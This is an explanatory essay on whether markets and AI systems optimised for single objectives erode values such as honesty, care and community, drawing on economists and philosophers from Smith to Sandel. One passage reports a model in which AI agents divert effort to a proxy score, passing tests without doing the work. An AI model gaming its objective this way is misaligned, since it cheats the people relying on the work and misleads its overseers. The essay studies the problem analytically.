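# Whether optimising markets and AI systems for single objectives erodes non-economic values

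## What are markets and AI systems optimising, and which values can that harm?

In a market, people exchange goods and services, usually for money. The resulting prices steer each good or service towards whoever will pay most for it. Philosophers and economists have argued for about three centuries over whether this makes societies richer but erodes fairness, dignity, honesty, community and care. These non-economic values matter to people, but prices reflect them poorly or not at all.

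Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the argument. Developers usually train an AI system to increase one measurable quantity, and companies now use such systems to screen job applicants, set prices and choose what people see on their screens. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a market price as one-dimensional and unambiguous, but a person's ethical values as many-sided, partly unspoken and hard to compare. A single number is much easier to optimise than a set of such values. Whether optimising it does harm depends on what the number includes, which is not obvious for markets.

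### What "efficient" means

Economists call an allocation efficient when resources go to the uses people value most. They usually measure value by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for the thing. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, imagine two economics professors who both want the one free parking space beside their department. Frank uses a wheelchair. Ted walks easily and is much richer. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone could count wellbeing in units:

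| | Frank | Ted |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the space to him (units) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Value of one more dollar to him (units) | 10 | 1 |
| The most he would pay | $100 | $200 |

If the university auctions the space, Ted wins it for a little over $100, although Frank would have gained five times as much from it. The result is still Pareto efficient, the sense of "efficient" most economists use, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. Ted would want at least $200 to give up the space, and Frank will not pay that.

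Now suppose the university gives Frank the space and forbids him to sell it. This is inefficient. Ted could offer $150, which is worth 1,500 units to Frank against the 1,000 he would give up, and Ted would come out ahead too. So the word does have content, since it identifies deals that would suit everyone and that something is blocking. It has no bearing on who needs the space more, or on who should own it to begin with. For Frank, ownership is most of what matters, because it decides whether he ends the day with $150 or with nothing. Che and Gale (2006) give this a formal treatment. In their analysis, selling at the market-clearing price can favour wealthy buyers over poorer ones who value the good more, and even handing it out at random can do better if the recipients may resell. (Resale also attracts speculators, which spoils some of the benefit.)

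Willingness to pay is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for how much good something does. Bar-Gill (2021), in *Willingness to Pay*, tries to measure how bad a proxy it is. In the paper's US data, a person at the seventieth percentile of wealth has 14.7 times as much as a person at the thirtieth. If a tax-funded government chooses between a project for the richer person and one for the poorer person by asking what each would pay, the richer person's project can win even when the other would do between 14 and 200 times as much good, depending on the scale of the projects. Willingness to pay is a much better proxy when people pay for what they get. A poor buyer's low offer for an expensive safety feature is real information, because she may need the money for rent and food, and a rule that made her buy the feature could leave her worse off.

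How often, then, do prices get a scarce good to the people who need it? Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity …*, compared selling a fixed supply at the market-clearing price with giving everybody an equal ration. The benchmark is what people would buy if all had the same income, and the loss from each method is its average squared distance from that benchmark. The advantage of prices over rationing comes out as

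δ = V[ε] − B²p²V[λ].

Here V[ε] is the variance of people's needs, V[λ] is the variance in what an extra dollar is worth to them, p is the price and B measures how strongly purchases respond to the price. Prices do better than rationing when needs differ widely and incomes are similar. In the opposite case rationing does better, and its advantage grows as the price rises.

### The first welfare theorem

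The formal case for markets rests on the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, under which any competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, supply matches demand at the prevailing prices, every buyer has chosen the best bundle of goods she can afford, and every firm has chosen its most profitable plan.

To prove this, suppose some other feasible allocation would help one person and hurt nobody. The person it helps did not buy that better bundle at the going prices, so it must cost more than she has. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least what they spend now, or they could already have afforded something slightly better. The new allocation therefore costs more in total than the present one. But firms have already chosen the production plans worth the most at those prices, so the economy cannot produce an allocation worth more, and the supposed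 improvement is impossible.

The argument depends on several conditions, which Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) together set out. A market must exist for everything that affects people's welfare. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given and know what they are trading. Their preferences must be stable and formed outside the market. Transactions must not harm or benefit anyone outside them. Economists call such effects externalities, and factory smoke is the usual example. Perrier adds an assumption that textbooks seldom state, a fixed list of whose welfare counts. *Markets* acknowledges that the strict conditions never all hold in practice, but adds that real prices still carry information about what people want and give others reasons to supply it.

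The theorem guarantees little even when all its conditions hold. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, points out that an economy can be Pareto efficient when a dictator consumes everything beyond what keeps his slaves alive, or when people starve, if feeding them would leave anyone else worse off. Hammond also notes that the theorem contains a value judgement, "consumer sovereignty", that what people choose is good for them. Governments that ban narcotics or make children go to school do not accept this in every case.

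The ways the theorem's conditions can fail are a reasonable guide to which values are exposed. The theorem does not address fairness at all. Bystanders are exposed wherever there are externalities. Goods that nobody can buy separately are also exposed. In Korinek's example, a job comes bundled with companionship, structure and a sense of belonging, and a worker who loses the job cannot buy those back.

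The standard theory assumes that markets don't change people's preferences, which causes a subtler problem. If trading in a market led people to care less about honesty, for example, an economist who kept judging outcomes by their current preferences would not detect the loss.

### In what sense a market maximises anything

Nobody sets a market's goal. Friedrich Hayek, the economist and defender of markets, thought this was their great merit, since it lets people with quite different ends use the same system. All the same, there is a quantity that a competitive equilibrium makes as large as possible, which Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, identified. Write Uᵢ for person i's utility, the economist's measure of how well an outcome satisfies that person's preferences. If utilities are concave, so that extra goods never bring increasing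 gains, and firms have no increasing returns to scale, the equilibrium maximises

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where each weight αᵢ is inversely proportional to the value of an extra dollar to that person.

In the parking example, Frank's weight is one tenth and Ted's is one. Weighting reduces Frank's 1,000 units to 100 and leaves Ted's at 200, so Ted gets the space. This converts wellbeing back into dollars. Argenziano and Gilboa call the principle "one dollar one vote". They show that if people respond to proportional changes in what they have, and are equally sensitive to them, each person's weight is their wealth.

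Negishi used the weighted sum in a new proof that an equilibrium exists, and did not propose it as a goal for anyone. The weights result from the equilibrium and depend on who owns what at the start. Argenziano and Gilboa therefore blame inequality on the starting endowments and not on trade, which only improves on them. With enough redistribution beforehand, and under stricter conditions, markets could reach almost any efficient allocation, including far more equal ones.

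To say that a market "optimises" is therefore shorthand for saying that its outcome maximises a formula that nobody in the market is trying to maximise. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) describe how, when utilities are homogeneous and concave, maximising a weighted geometric mean of everyone's utility yields a competitive equilibrium, so a computer can find the market outcome by solving an ordinary optimisation problem.

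Each firm in Negishi's model, by contrast, aims only to pick the production plan that is worth most at the going prices. Real firms have other aims too, but profit is still an objective in the full sense, because people choose it, measure it and hold managers to account for falling short of it.

### How an AI system gets its objective

An AI system's objective is even more literal. *Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) describes an optimisation problem as a function to maximise, variables the optimiser can set, and constraints on their values. In machine learning, the variables are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them. A training program scores the model's output, shifts those numbers slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. Engineers call the score a reward if they want it to rise and a loss if they want it to fall.

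The reward in chess is easy to write down: +1 for a win, −1 for a defeat and 0 for a draw. Most things that people want from software, such as a satisfied reader or a well-made program, can't be written as a formula, so designers use proxies such as clicks, tests passed or the approval of human raters. These proxies differ from what people want even before any optimising begins, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have proved that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off.

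Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that gaps in an AI system's objective are often unavoidable, like the gaps in an employment contract. An employer cannot foresee every situation, and a court could not verify some of those she does foresee. Law and custom fill in much of what a human employee's contract leaves out, but an AI system gets that help only if its designers find a way to build it in.

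Designers often combine several goals into one objective. If they use a weighted sum, the result is still a single number, and the weights determine how much of one goal will make up for the loss of another.

### Where the comparison holds, and where it fails

The comparison between markets and AI works best for firms. LaCroix and Bengio liken learning systems to corporations: both adapt, both try to raise some measure of success within constraints, and whoever delegates a task to either has trouble specifying what she wants. They add a thought experiment about rules. Would a profit-maximising company earn more if some law disappeared? If so, the company is already operating right at the edge of that law, and they take corporate lobbying as strong evidence that the answer is often yes. (The mathematics behind this is firm for linear problems. In other kinds, the best solution may lie well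 inside the limits.)

They do not list any differences, but for markets as a whole the differences are large. A developer can rewrite a reward function, whereas a government that wants to change the weights in a market outcome has to change who owns or earns what. Buyers can also bring their own values into a market. Korinek observes that if enough shoppers insist on eggs from hens kept in humane conditions, the market will supply them, at least where shoppers can find out how the hens live. AI training has no comparable way to bring in a value that designers leave out of the reward.

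Prices can also check a bad objective, up to a point. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents care partly about profit and partly about a proxy score, such as passing tests without doing the work. An agent with computing capacity A diverts an amount b to the score so as to maximise

mΠ(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit, f is the score, and m is the share of profit expected to survive a loss that hits the whole economy. When agents everywhere divert capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, and this draws the agents some way back towards it.

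This brake works only because the agents value profit, and it does not account for harm to others. In the model, diversion makes the economy-wide loss more likely, but each investor in AI capacity treats that likelihood as given, so the added risk is an externality. The risk also weakens the brake. A higher chance of loss lowers m, which multiplies profit but not the score, so useful work becomes less attractive to the agent just when the economy needs more of it.

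Perrier examines what happens to the welfare theorem when AI systems trade on people's behalf. An AI delegate chooses according to its own objective, but the theorem is about the welfare of the person it acts for. The proof above relied on the step that a person who could have afforded something better would have bought it. When a delegate does the buying, that step fails unless the delegate's objective matches the person's welfare or somebody bears the cost of the difference.

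### Erosion, subordination and entrenchment

People who say that markets or AI "destroy values" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Erosion means that people come to hold a value, or act on it, less than before. For example, neighbours on a street might lend each other ladders and drills until a rental app arrives. Some start to charge, and a few years later hardly anyone thinks of a ladder as something to lend. The drop in lending would not establish erosion, because renting may simply be more convenient. Testing for erosion would mean following the same people over time, comparing them with a similar street that never had the app, and checking whether they still help each other in ways the app doesn't cover, such as carrying a sofa upstairs.

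Under subordination, people still hold a value but follow the objective whenever the two conflict. A home-care nurse believes that lonely patients deserve ten minutes of conversation, but her schedule counts completed visits, so she leaves. She would still say that conversation matters as much as it ever did. The evidence for subordination is that stated values hold steady while choices follow the objective, and it is stronger if the conversations resume on quiet days. Korinek offers some reasons why economic value so often wins: human concern for others evolved in small groups and weakens with distance, a price is clearer than an ethical consideration, and the person with the fewest qualms tends to get the business.

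Entrenchment is subordination that has become hard to reverse. Suppose a town's shops move to a retail park beside the motorway. Residents may still prefer the old high street and might well vote to have it back, but by now its shops are flats, the bus route has closed and most families have bought a second car. Establishing entrenchment requires checking over time whether the value recovers once the original pressure has gone and, failing that, what a reversal would cost and who could block it.

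Bar-Gill describes one way entrenchment could arise. A government that chooses policies by individual willingness to pay will tend to favour the rich. Those policies make the rich richer, so they can pay more in the next round. If officials instead use one average figure for everybody, as US agencies commonly do when they value reductions in the risk of death, inequality can shrink over time.

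## Why have markets been thought to make people richer and better behaved?

Many eighteenth-century writers thought trade would make people gentler and more honest, an idea scholars call the *doux commerce* ("gentle commerce") thesis. The French political philosopher Montesquieu gave it its best-known form in Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), where he calls it "almost a general rule" that gentle morals and commerce go together. He thought trade shows people how other nations live, and that the comparison cures them of destructive prejudices. He also thought that nations that trade come to need each other, which inclines them to peace.

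Montesquieu, the most famous advocate of this thesis, thought commerce also did harm. He wrote that it softens barbarous morals but corrupts "pure" ones. Where people care only about trade, they do even small kindnesses for money. Their sense of "exact justice" keeps them from robbing a neighbour but also makes them reluctant to give up what the neighbour owes them. He added that hospitality is rare in commercial countries and common among bandits. A reader who values hospitality could fairly call this an erosion of non-economic values.

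### How trade could reward honesty

Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, found writers of the period oddly vague about how trade would improve anyone. The most detailed account he could find was in a commercial handbook by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. In this account, a merchant depends on credit, which depends on his good name, so he avoids vice, or at least behaves decently where present and future acquaintances might see him.

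Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher and economist, argued in his lectures that a dealer who makes perhaps 20 contracts a day cannot gain as much by cheating as he would lose by merely appearing to cheat (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). As an invented example, suppose each honest contract earns him £1 and one fraud would bring in an extra £10. If word gets round and he loses a single day's business, he loses £20, twice what he gained from the fraud. A dealer who makes one such contract a month would have to lose more than ten months' business before the fraud left him worse off.

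The mechanism therefore works only if the victim discovers the fraud, other customers hear about it, and the dealer expects to stay in business. It gives a dealer no reason to be honest with a tourist who will never return, or about a defect that will stay hidden for years.

Trade may make people behave better without improving their character. Smith thought the Dutch kept their word better than other Europeans because they traded more, and he put this down to self-interest, which he considered just as strong in an Englishman. On that account, trade makes honesty more profitable but may not make people value it more. *Virtuous Markets*, an essay on the market as a school of character, goes further and argues that markets reward many virtues and so "presumably" reinforce and spread them. The step from rewarding virtues to reinforcing them is the hardest part of the argument, and the essay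 only presumes it. A note in the essay concedes that faking trustworthiness may sometimes be more profitable than having it. To show that trade makes people value honesty more, a researcher would have to find traders behaving more honestly even when nobody could catch them.

Smith had another argument, which doesn't rely on reputation. In Part II of the lectures he compared Glasgow, where almost nobody kept more than one servant, with Edinburgh. Glasgow went several years without a capital crime, while Edinburgh had some every year. Smith blamed dependency, which he thought corrupted people more than anything else, and he credited commerce with offering ordinary people better wages and a living of their own. The comparison doesn't prove much, because the two cities differed in too many ways. In Chapter II of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he describes a spaniel fawning on its master for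 food, and says that people also fawn when they have no other way to get help. People with wages can buy their food instead, and prices are a poor measure of that independence.

### Specialisation and its cost to the worker

Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* that the division of labour is the main reason work becomes more productive. Each person does one job, gets good at it, and makes far more of one thing than she can use. She must exchange the surplus for everything else she needs. That takes the cooperation of "great multitudes", Smith observed, though a whole life is scarcely long enough to make a few friends. She therefore can't rely on affection for her bread, and appeals to the baker's interest instead.

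Adam Smith also worried about the division of labour. A man who spends his life on a few simple operations never has to solve a problem, so he loses the habit of thinking. Smith expected him to become "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become", and wanted government to prevent this, chiefly through schooling. The division of labour that makes the worker productive also damages his mind, even if nobody is greedy or dishonest. His employer has no reason to take that damage into account unless workers demand higher pay for dull jobs.

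### How much richer, and how much of it is due to markets?

Economists usually measure prosperity by GDP per person, the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year, divided by its population. The world average rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, or about 1.3% a year, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). Growth has been faster lately. Our World in Data's *Growth of global GDP per capita has been remarkably steady* puts the average at just above $11,000 in 1994 and around $21,000 in 2024, after adjusting for inflation and living costs.

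The gains reached many of the poor. Our World in Data's *A history of global living conditions* reports that the share of people in poverty has fallen wherever one draws the poverty line, while the world's population grew sevenfold. But the gains have been unequal. Average incomes in rich countries are more than 50 times those in the poorest, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024).

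The early figures are rough because no country had full official statistics before 1900, and historians often estimate incomes from wages and the size of towns. But even if people in 1820 were twice as rich as the estimates suggest, incomes would still have risen almost sevenfold. GDP also leaves out most non-economic values, which is a more serious limitation for this question, since it could rise just as fast in a country that was losing its hospitality.

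It is harder to say how much credit markets deserve. The Groningen researchers find that the world economy accelerated only after 1820, decades after Montesquieu and Smith described commercial societies, and they call the growth that followed "technology-driven". Markets may well have encouraged the technology by rewarding inventors, but trade had gone on for centuries without comparable growth.

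Comparing countries raises the same doubt. In 1950, Taiwan's income per person was $1,400, about the same as in Bolivia, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to Our World in Data's *Which countries achieved economic growth?*, Taiwan's had reached $42,300 by 2016. All four had markets, so something else must explain much of the difference in their growth.

*Moral Views of Market Society*, by the sociologists Fourcade and Healy (2007), reviews several accounts of how institutions affect economic growth. Acemoglu and colleagues traced weak economies today to colonisers who extracted wealth without settling. Evans found that successful industrial policy needed both a capable civil service and good links between officials and private firms. Greif compared medieval merchants from Genoa, who relied on formal contracts, with Maghribi traders, who relied on personal ties. Both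 systems worked well at home, but formal contracts let the Genoese expand much further. Even Rajan and Zingales, who favour free markets, call free enterprise a "delicate plant" that vested interests will choke unless governments protect it. So markets probably contributed a great deal to modern growth, but mostly where other institutions allowed them to.

### Hayek and ends that nobody has to rank

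Friedrich Hayek defended markets by arguing against central planning, so his case doesn't depend on markets improving anyone's character. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), as Fourcade and Healy summarise it, he argued that central planning needs coercion to select and carry out its plans, and that the coercion builds up into tyranny. Suppose a planning office decides who gets a town's limited supply of bricks. A congregation wants a chapel, a football club wants changing rooms and some parents want a nursery. The office cannot divide the bricks without deciding how much each purpose matters, and the townspeople share no ranking that would settle it. Whatever ranking the office adopts, some of them will have to work towards purposes they reject.

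Now suppose a merchant sells the bricks. Nobody has to decide whether worship matters more than football, and the merchant need not approve of either. Buyers and sellers only have to accept the rules of property and contract. Hayek sees money as a means to whatever people care about, including prayer, charity and looking after children. He thinks it makes little sense to complain that markets put economic values above others, because hardly anyone wants money for its own sake.

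But a ranking emerges anyway. If the football club can raise £9,000 and the parents £3,000, the club gets the bricks, even if most of the town would rather have the nursery. In Fourcade and Healy's summary, critics of the claim that markets bring liberty reply that people get only as much freedom as their money can buy. The auction for the parking space also favoured people with more money, but here the bidding decides which purposes a town can pursue, and a cause whose supporters have no money gets nothing.

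Hayek's defenders can answer, often correctly, that a planning office would favour whoever had political influence. They can also accept some redistribution, and Hayek himself supported a guaranteed minimum income. Redistribution answers a good part of the objection, since parents with more money could build their nursery without asking anyone to rank it. It does less for ends that people cannot buy separately, such as a say in how their town is run. Frey and Stutzer, economists cited by Fourcade and Healy, found that income and employment make people happier, but not as much as being able to take a meaningful part in politics. Hayek's argument is a strong reply to the idea that a market must serve a single value, but a much weaker reason to think that every value will get its share.

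### Civilising, destructive or feeble?

Belief in gentle commerce faded in the nineteenth century. European trade had long brought violence to Africa, Asia and the Americas, Hirschman writes, and with the Industrial Revolution "the havoc came home". He sorts the theories that followed by whether their authors thought markets had swept older institutions away, and whether they welcomed the result:

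| | Good effects | Bad effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Markets dominate** | *Doux commerce*: trade makes people honest and peaceable | Self-destruction: markets wear away the morals they rely on |
| **Older institutions persist** | Feudal blessings: the past leaves a useful variety of ideas | Feudal shackles: the past holds markets back |

Hirschman contrasts three views of markets, as civilising, destructive or feeble. Karl Marx contributed to the self-destruction thesis, which holds that capitalism undermines its own foundations, by describing how it dissolved family and other traditional ties. Joseph Schumpeter and Louis Hartz illustrate the feeble view. Writing during the First World War, Schumpeter argued that capitalism was peaceful by nature but had failed to displace an aristocratic taste for heroics. Hartz thought that America suffered from having no feudal past. Without real conservatives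 or socialists to argue with, Franklin Roosevelt could present the New Deal as mere experiment, and Hirschman thinks this left its reforms without a philosophy to defend them when opponents attacked.

Economists who liked markets stopped claiming that trade improves people, and Hirschman's main explanation is their own theory of perfect competition. In the perfectly competitive market of the first welfare theorem, buyers and sellers are anonymous. They never bargain and have no reason to deal with the same person twice, so no ties form. The civilising effect needs a market with haggling, regular customers and reputations to lose. If Hirschman is right, making a market more efficient by removing personal dealings could also remove some of what made it civilising.

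Real markets are often more sociable than those described in the theory. Fourcade and Healy cite research on bazaars, where people deal within small networks they trust because they know little about what they are buying, and on early eBay, where traders filled bulletin boards and discussion groups. The German sociologist Georg Simmel found a social bond in competition itself, because rivals for a customer's favour have to study what she wants. His French contemporary Émile Durkheim, however, thought self-interest brought people together only briefly, and that lasting ties came from the duties that grow up around their contracts.

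Hirschman himself thought that markets very probably civilise and corrode at the same time. Regular trade teaches people to trust strangers, but it also gets them into the habit of calculating in the rest of their lives. He saw no contradiction in this, just as a firm can have both income and expenses. Evidence for one effect therefore does not refute the other, and it is more useful to find out when one outweighs the other. He found it harder to reconcile the theory that markets destroy the older society with the theory that they are too weak to overcome it. Both could be true in the same place only if markets destroyed everything good in that society and left everything bad intact.

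### Markets as moral projects

All these theories treat the market and morality as separate things, one of which acts on the other. Fourcade and Healy describe a newer approach that rejects this separation. In this approach, people set up and limit markets in the name of what they believe is right, including efficiency.

The moral boundaries of markets change over time. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer showed that profiting from a death once seemed sacrilegious, and that the life insurance business grew by presenting a policy as a responsible way to provide for one's family. In the late nineteenth century, children left the American labour market as adults came to regard them as priceless. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, blood donation in the United States went from a gift to a partly commercial trade and back again. Japanese businesses before the Second World War regarded cartels as a normal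 part of a world of mutual obligation, until experts condemned them as inefficient.

These cases show that non-economic values can override a market, as they did over child labour. They also make the erosion of such values harder to identify. When families began to buy life insurance, they may have lost some of their reverence for death, or they may have found a new way to honour an old duty to their dependants, and we can't tell which from sales figures. Fourcade and Healy use "moral" as many sociologists do, to mean whatever a group treats as good or legitimate. That definition is enough to explain how people came to see child labour as shameful, but not to justify their view.

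## Why have critics thought that markets displace values without a price?

In *The Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels (1848) accused the bourgeoisie, the class that owned the factories and businesses, of leaving no tie between people except self-interest and "callous 'cash payment'". They objected to how little had replaced the old ties, which had bound people to what they mockingly called their "natural superiors", but they did not want lords and servants back.

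Marx had described the mechanism four years earlier, in manuscripts that Singer (1973) quotes in *Altruism and Commerce*. He argued that money lets its owner buy from other people what he would otherwise have to win from them. An ugly man can buy the company of beautiful women, so his ugliness stops mattering. Marx thought that in a properly human world, people could exchange "love only for love, trust for trust".

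Suppose a woman moves to a village and her roof leaks. Without money, she has to get to know people, help with their roofs and become somebody they want to help. With money, she can hire a roofer and doesn't need her neighbours, so the friendships may never form, even though nobody has become more selfish. That is a loss if they would have liked each other, but a benefit if the neighbours are bigots. Adam Smith had praised commerce for freeing people from dependence, and Marx described the loss of personal ties that came with it.

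### Labour, land and money as commodities

The economic historian Karl Polanyi thought that markets were old but that a society run by them was new. *The Great Transformation* (Polanyi, 1944) describes how guilds, custom and statute used to settle who worked for whom, at what wage, and who could hold land. No one in England or France discussed a free market in labour until the 1790s.

Polanyi defines a commodity as something people produce for sale, such as bread or cloth. Labour, land and money do not fit this definition. Labour is what people do with their lives, and nobody has children in order to supply the labour market. Land is nature, and money is a token that banks and governments create. Polanyi calls the treatment of all three as commodities a fiction, but one that factories needed. A merchant who handed out wool to cottagers lost little if the work stopped. A factory owner who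 had invested heavily in specialised machinery needed a steady supply of workers, materials and credit, and in a commercial society he could get them only by buying them.

Polanyi argued that nobody can leave labour unused, or move it about, without doing the same to the person who supplies it. Unsold cloth can sit in a warehouse when demand falls, but a worker whose labour goes unsold still has to eat. On this account, the market subordinates other values even if people still hold them. A family may care as much as ever about living near the grandparents and still leave when the mill closes.

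Polanyi thought that complete markets in labour, land and money would bring about "the demolition of society". People prevented this by resisting. In what he called the "double movement", markets in ordinary goods spread across the world while factory laws, trade unions and other protections restricted the markets in labour, land and money.

Polanyi did not think that all protection from the market worked. In 1795, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire decided to top up low wages on a scale tied to the price of bread. When a standard loaf cost one shilling, a man was to have three shillings a week, plus one shilling and sixpence for his wife and for each other member of his family. A couple with two children was therefore guaranteed seven shillings and sixpence. If the man's employer cut his wage from five shillings to four, the parish made up the difference, so the employer had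 no reason to pay more and the man had no reason to work well. Polanyi blamed the scheme for pauperising the countryside. He conceded that a free labour market eventually made everyone better off financially, but he didn't think the money made up for the social destruction.

That judgement is hard to test. No country has left labour, land and money entirely to the market, so there is nothing to compare the protected societies with. Polanyi can also count almost any regulation as society protecting itself, including regulations that some industry wanted for its own profit.

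If he is right about the double movement, though, the market's hold over other values may not become permanent, because the people it hurts organise against it, although what they organise may be worse. The Ideas Letter's *The Next Great Transformation* retells his account of Germany in the early 1930s, where democratic governments used austerity to stay on the gold standard until voters gave up on democracy. Western Europe's post-war welfare states, by contrast, protected people without dictatorship. The essay is mainly about AI. It predicts a similar upheaval in work, income and status, and warns that it is harder for a single country to organise protection now that capital can leave so easily.

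### Hirsch and the moral inheritance

The economist Fred Hirsch thought that markets also damage values they depend on. Satz (2019), in *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?*, illustrates this dependence with a gap in employment contracts, which can't specify exactly how hard an employee must work. The gap doesn't matter much if the employee is conscientious, but otherwise the employer has to pay supervisors.

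According to Rodrigues and Carvalho (2005), in *The Continuing Relevance of Fred Hirsch's Insights on Markets and Morality*, Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that capitalism inherited conscientiousness from religion and from older, close-knit communities, then used it up without replacing it. In his account, people moved around more and dealt with more strangers. They also got used to specific rewards for specific acts, which weakened the conscience that had made them behave well without reward.

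Hirsch described another mechanism, which doesn't require anyone's morals to change. Imagine ten families who look after each other's children. One reasonably decides to hire a childminder and drops out, leaving the other nine with fewer people to call on. Another family leaves, then two more, until the last few have to hire somebody too, even though all ten may have preferred the old arrangement. Hirsch called this the "tyranny of small decisions". The result can become entrenched, because one family can't restart the circle alone. Satz finds the same pattern in public services. A household that pays for private security has less reason to campaign for a safer neighbourhood, so the campaign loses a member.

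Hirsch's argument that markets run down an inherited morality is weaker. Hirschman complained that Hirsch never clearly explained how this happens. Rodrigues and Carvalho think this complaint overlooks what Hirsch wrote about rewards, but they find him inconsistent. He criticised other economists for treating altruism as a stock that runs down with use, and then described morality as a legacy that runs down with time. They also point out that religion has survived in some very commercial societies, and that the people who built the protections Polanyi described were acting on moral convictions that the market had evidently not destroyed.

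Hirschman himself thought that public spirit declines if people never use it and runs short if they are asked to use it too much, and that nobody knows at what point either happens. This is probably closer to the truth than the idea that public spirit is a fixed inheritance, but it fits almost any evidence.

### Titmuss and Arrow on paid blood

The best-known argument about whether payment erodes altruism concerns blood. Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, compared Britain, where donors gave blood without payment, with the United States, where many sold it. His two main claims in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) were that bought blood was worse, because sellers, unlike donors, have a reason to hide an illness, and that a market in blood would make people less willing to give it.

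Singer reports that blood donations in England and Wales rose by 31% between 1961 and 1967, while American blood banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors collected less and commercial banks collected more. In New York, voluntary community donations fell from 20% of the supply in 1956 to 1% in 1966. Singer adds that American blood cost five to fifteen times as much per unit as British blood and was much more likely to carry hepatitis.

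Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists who had proved the modern welfare theorems, accepted the point about quality but could not see why a market would reduce giving. He argued that opening a market adds an option and takes none away. A woman who enjoys giving blood can still give it, and it should make no difference to her that a stranger is selling his. Arrow also preferred to rely on ethics only where prices fail, because he did not want to use up "the scarce resources of altruistic motivation".

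Singer, defending Titmuss, concedes that a market takes away nobody's right to give, but argues that it changes what they can give. One of Titmuss's donors, a young machine operator, explained that blood doesn't come from supermarkets, so people have to come forward. Before there is a market, she can give a stranger something that money can't buy, whereas afterwards he could have bought the same thing for, say, $50. She can still give blood, but she has lost the option that moved her to do it, and Arrow's argument only works if she doesn't care about the difference.

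The survey doesn't show how many donors care whether a market exists. Nearly 80% of some 3,800 answers showed a sense of responsibility to others, but Singer admits that these people might have kept giving alongside a market. The comparisons between countries are also weak evidence. Japan, for example, began paying for blood in 1951 because American forces in Korea needed it, so the effects of payment are hard to separate from those of a surge in demand. On whether altruism is scarce, Singer cites an experiment in which motorists were more likely to help a woman with a broken-down car if they had just passed somebody helping another. This suggests that altruism can spread by example, at least briefly.

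Later events mostly supported the claim about quality. *Good Blood, Bad Blood, and the Market* (2008) concludes that Titmuss argued badly but was substantially correct. It reports that imported blood products had almost certainly given the AIDS virus to more than half of Britain's severe haemophiliacs. These infections show the danger of bad blood but have little bearing on whether payment discourages donors. Satz thinks later experiments on payment have proved Arrow wrong on that question as well.

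In *Last Best Gifts*, Healy credits Titmuss's book with prompting America's return to voluntary blood donation, so whatever the market had done to giving could be reversed.

### Which goods should stay out of the market?

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that each kind of good has a shared meaning, which determines how people should distribute it. Public office should go to the qualified, for example, and love to whomever the lover chooses. He complains that money intrudes into these separate spheres. In a passage quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, he observes that we already have words for selling things that people understand are not for sale, such as bribery, prostitution and simony (the sale of church offices). Without boundaries between the spheres, someone who does well in business can also buy a judge's verdict and a bishopric.

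The trouble is that shared meanings can be wrong. Critics of child labour, for example, had to oppose the prevailing meaning of childhood.

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, argues that people value things in different ways. They use some goods, cherish others, and value still others because they share them. Willingness to pay measures only how much they value something. Rodrigues and Carvalho apply her distinctions to Hirsch. The worth of a gift depends partly on why the giver gave it. A public park is worth something to a town partly because anybody may walk in. If the town divides it into private gardens, every household may end up with more grass, but the town loses a place that belongs to everyone, and no household can buy that for itself. Anderson adds that people are not fully free unless they have places where they can act on these different kinds of value.

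Satz relies much less on meanings in her 2010 book *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*. She looks for weak agency, where someone in the deal doesn't understand it or had no part in deciding on it, and for vulnerability, where someone is so desperate that the other side can dictate terms. She also asks whether the market does extreme harm, either to the people in it or to everyone's standing as equals. Child labour involves weak agency because the parents make the bargain. A market in votes would damage equal standing, even if every seller were well informed and content with the price, because the rich could buy a larger say. By these criteria, the same market can be acceptable in one country and not in another.

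Michael Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) separates two objections to markets that people often treat as one. The fairness objection is that buying and selling isn't truly voluntary for people in need, and that the more money can buy, the worse it is to have little. Connective Tissue's piece of the same title applies this to businesses that sell company to lonely people. If willingness to pay decides who gets company, the poor will be lonelier. The corruption objection is that a sale can degrade the thing sold. Sandel thinks auctioning children for adoption, for example, would promote the wrong way of valuing them even if every buyer turned out to be a kind parent.

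If everyone had the same income, most of what was wrong with auctioning the disabled parking space would disappear, although auctioning children would still look wrong to most people. Redistribution can therefore answer the fairness objection, but anyone who accepts the corruption objection will want to keep some goods off the market however equal incomes become.

### Is the meaning of payment only a convention?

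Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, who teach at Georgetown University, reject nearly all of this. *If You Can Reply for Money, You Can Reply for Free* summarises their thesis that anything permissible to do for free is also permissible to do for money. In their view, a contract killing is wrong because it is a killing, and the fee adds nothing to the wrong. They accept that governments may regulate markets to prevent exploitation or protect third parties. They argue against what they call the semiotic objection, that a sale is wrong because of what it expresses.

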